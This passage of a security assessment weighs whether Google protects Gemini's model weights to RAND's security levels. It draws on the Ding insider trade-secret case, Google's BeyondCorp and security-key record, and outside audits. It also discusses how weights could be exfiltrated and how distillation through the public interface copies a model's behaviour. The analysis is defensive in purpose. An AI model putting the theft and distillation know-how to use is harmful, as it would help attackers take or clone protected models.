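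According to the indictment, Google had detected a separate upload a few weeks earlier, in early December, and questioned Ding. He said he wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the year of earlier uploads, which Google found in his network history only after it learned about the company, about 19 months after the first upload.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he stole more than 2,000 pages describing Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, a network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

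The judge threw out half of the verdict in August. He found too little evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that the trade secret convictions stand and that Ding is appealing. The Wire China (2026) adds that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anyone.

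### What the case implies for weights

Weights would have been much harder to take in this way. Two thousand pages of text take up perhaps ten megabytes, and a terabyte of weights is about 100,000 times as large. Nobody could paste that much data into a notes application, and uploading it from a laptop would be far easier to spot. Ding's job also gave him good reason to read about data centres, but prosecutors did not say that he could copy the weights of Google's models.

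The case is also old, since Ding did most of his copying before Google had a Frontier Safety Framework and three years before it added measures against insiders.

It is still useful evidence about how Google dealt with a dishonest employee. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge found the trial evidence showed Ding's theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Yet Google missed most of it for a year and a half, and when it caught him copying files, it accepted a signed statement.

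Ding falls into RAND's OC3 category because he was an insider with few resources. SL2 is not meant to stop such people, so the theft could have happened even with good SL2 protection. It is evidence against any claim that Google's defences as a whole were at SL3 in 2022 and 2023. Google may have guarded its weights more closely than its design documents, as RAND would advise, but some of the same monitoring and staff checks probably covered both.

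The insider measures in level 2+ fit this case well. An insider risk team connects facts that mean little separately, such as a long stay abroad, a second job and a badge used while its owner is in another country, so it might have caught Ding early. But such a team relies on noticing suspicious behaviour, and a thief with no start-up to promote would probably show less of it. Limits on outgoing data, which Google names only from level 3, do not depend on the thief behaving suspiciously.

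The stolen papers could also help an attacker steal weights, because they described the machines and software on which Google trains its models. If Ding really kept the papers to himself, this has not happened.

### Google's record in security

Google's record against outsiders is stronger, although it includes one serious failure. In January 2010 the company disclosed that attackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. It then redesigned staff access, under the name BeyondCorp, so that connecting from inside the office is no longer enough for a user to be trusted. An intruder on the network still has to get past checks on the user and the device.

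Google also began to require hardware security keys for all staff in early 2017. In 2018 it said that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on a work account since then. Such keys are part of RAND's SL2 benchmark. They are among the best defences against outsiders impersonating an employee, but they did not stop Ding, who was an employee using his own credentials.

The verdict against Ding also counts slightly in Google's favour. American law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, so the jury must have accepted that Google had done so. But a company could meet that standard without coming near SL3.

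Independent auditors regularly examine Google Cloud against general standards such as ISO 27001 and SOC 2. They check, for example, whether the company controls access and responds to incidents as it says it does. These audits are better evidence than Google's own statements, and some of the same infrastructure may well protect Gemini. But these standards, like the government rules that RAND borrows for its higher levels, were not written for the problem of letting researchers use weights while preventing them from copying them.

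Google has not published an independent audit of the systems that hold Gemini's weights, or the results of any penetration test on them. Judging by its general record, an opportunistic outsider would probably fail to steal the weights, and stopping such attackers is most of what SL2 requires. The best public evidence on insiders is a failure from 2022 and 2023 and a list of measures from 2026 that might have prevented it. There is no public evidence on whether Google has put those measures in place around the weights, which would do more than any other fact to settle whether it meets level 2+. There is also no public evidence that it has reached SL3 or SL4.

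### Has anyone stolen Gemini's weights?

No theft of Gemini's weights is publicly known. Copies of Gemma, a family of smaller models, are easy to find because Google publishes those weights itself.

The lack of public reports of theft is only slightly reassuring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 10 per cent chance that someone had stolen the weights, and that three in ten such thefts become public. Hearing nothing would lower the chance only to about 7 per cent. A theft can also take a long time to become public. Almost two years passed between Ding's first upload and his indictment, even though Google found him and called in the authorities.

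People can also copy some of what Gemini does without obtaining its weights. They send it a very large number of questions through the public interface and train their own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. They also need a model to start from and enough computing power to train it. The resulting model has different weights and imitates Gemini on the kinds of question they asked, but it may be much weaker on other kinds.

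Distillation harms Google, and it could spread a dangerous ability if the model's answers contained one. The defences against it are deployment measures: limits on how many questions an account may ask, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and refusals. Locked storage and background checks do not help, because the copier never accesses the stored weights. The exception is a disputed attack, listed by RAND, in which someone works out the weights themselves from a model's answers. A report that somebody had "cloned" Gemini through its public interface would therefore usually be evidence about how well Google monitors its users, not evidence that the weights had leaked.
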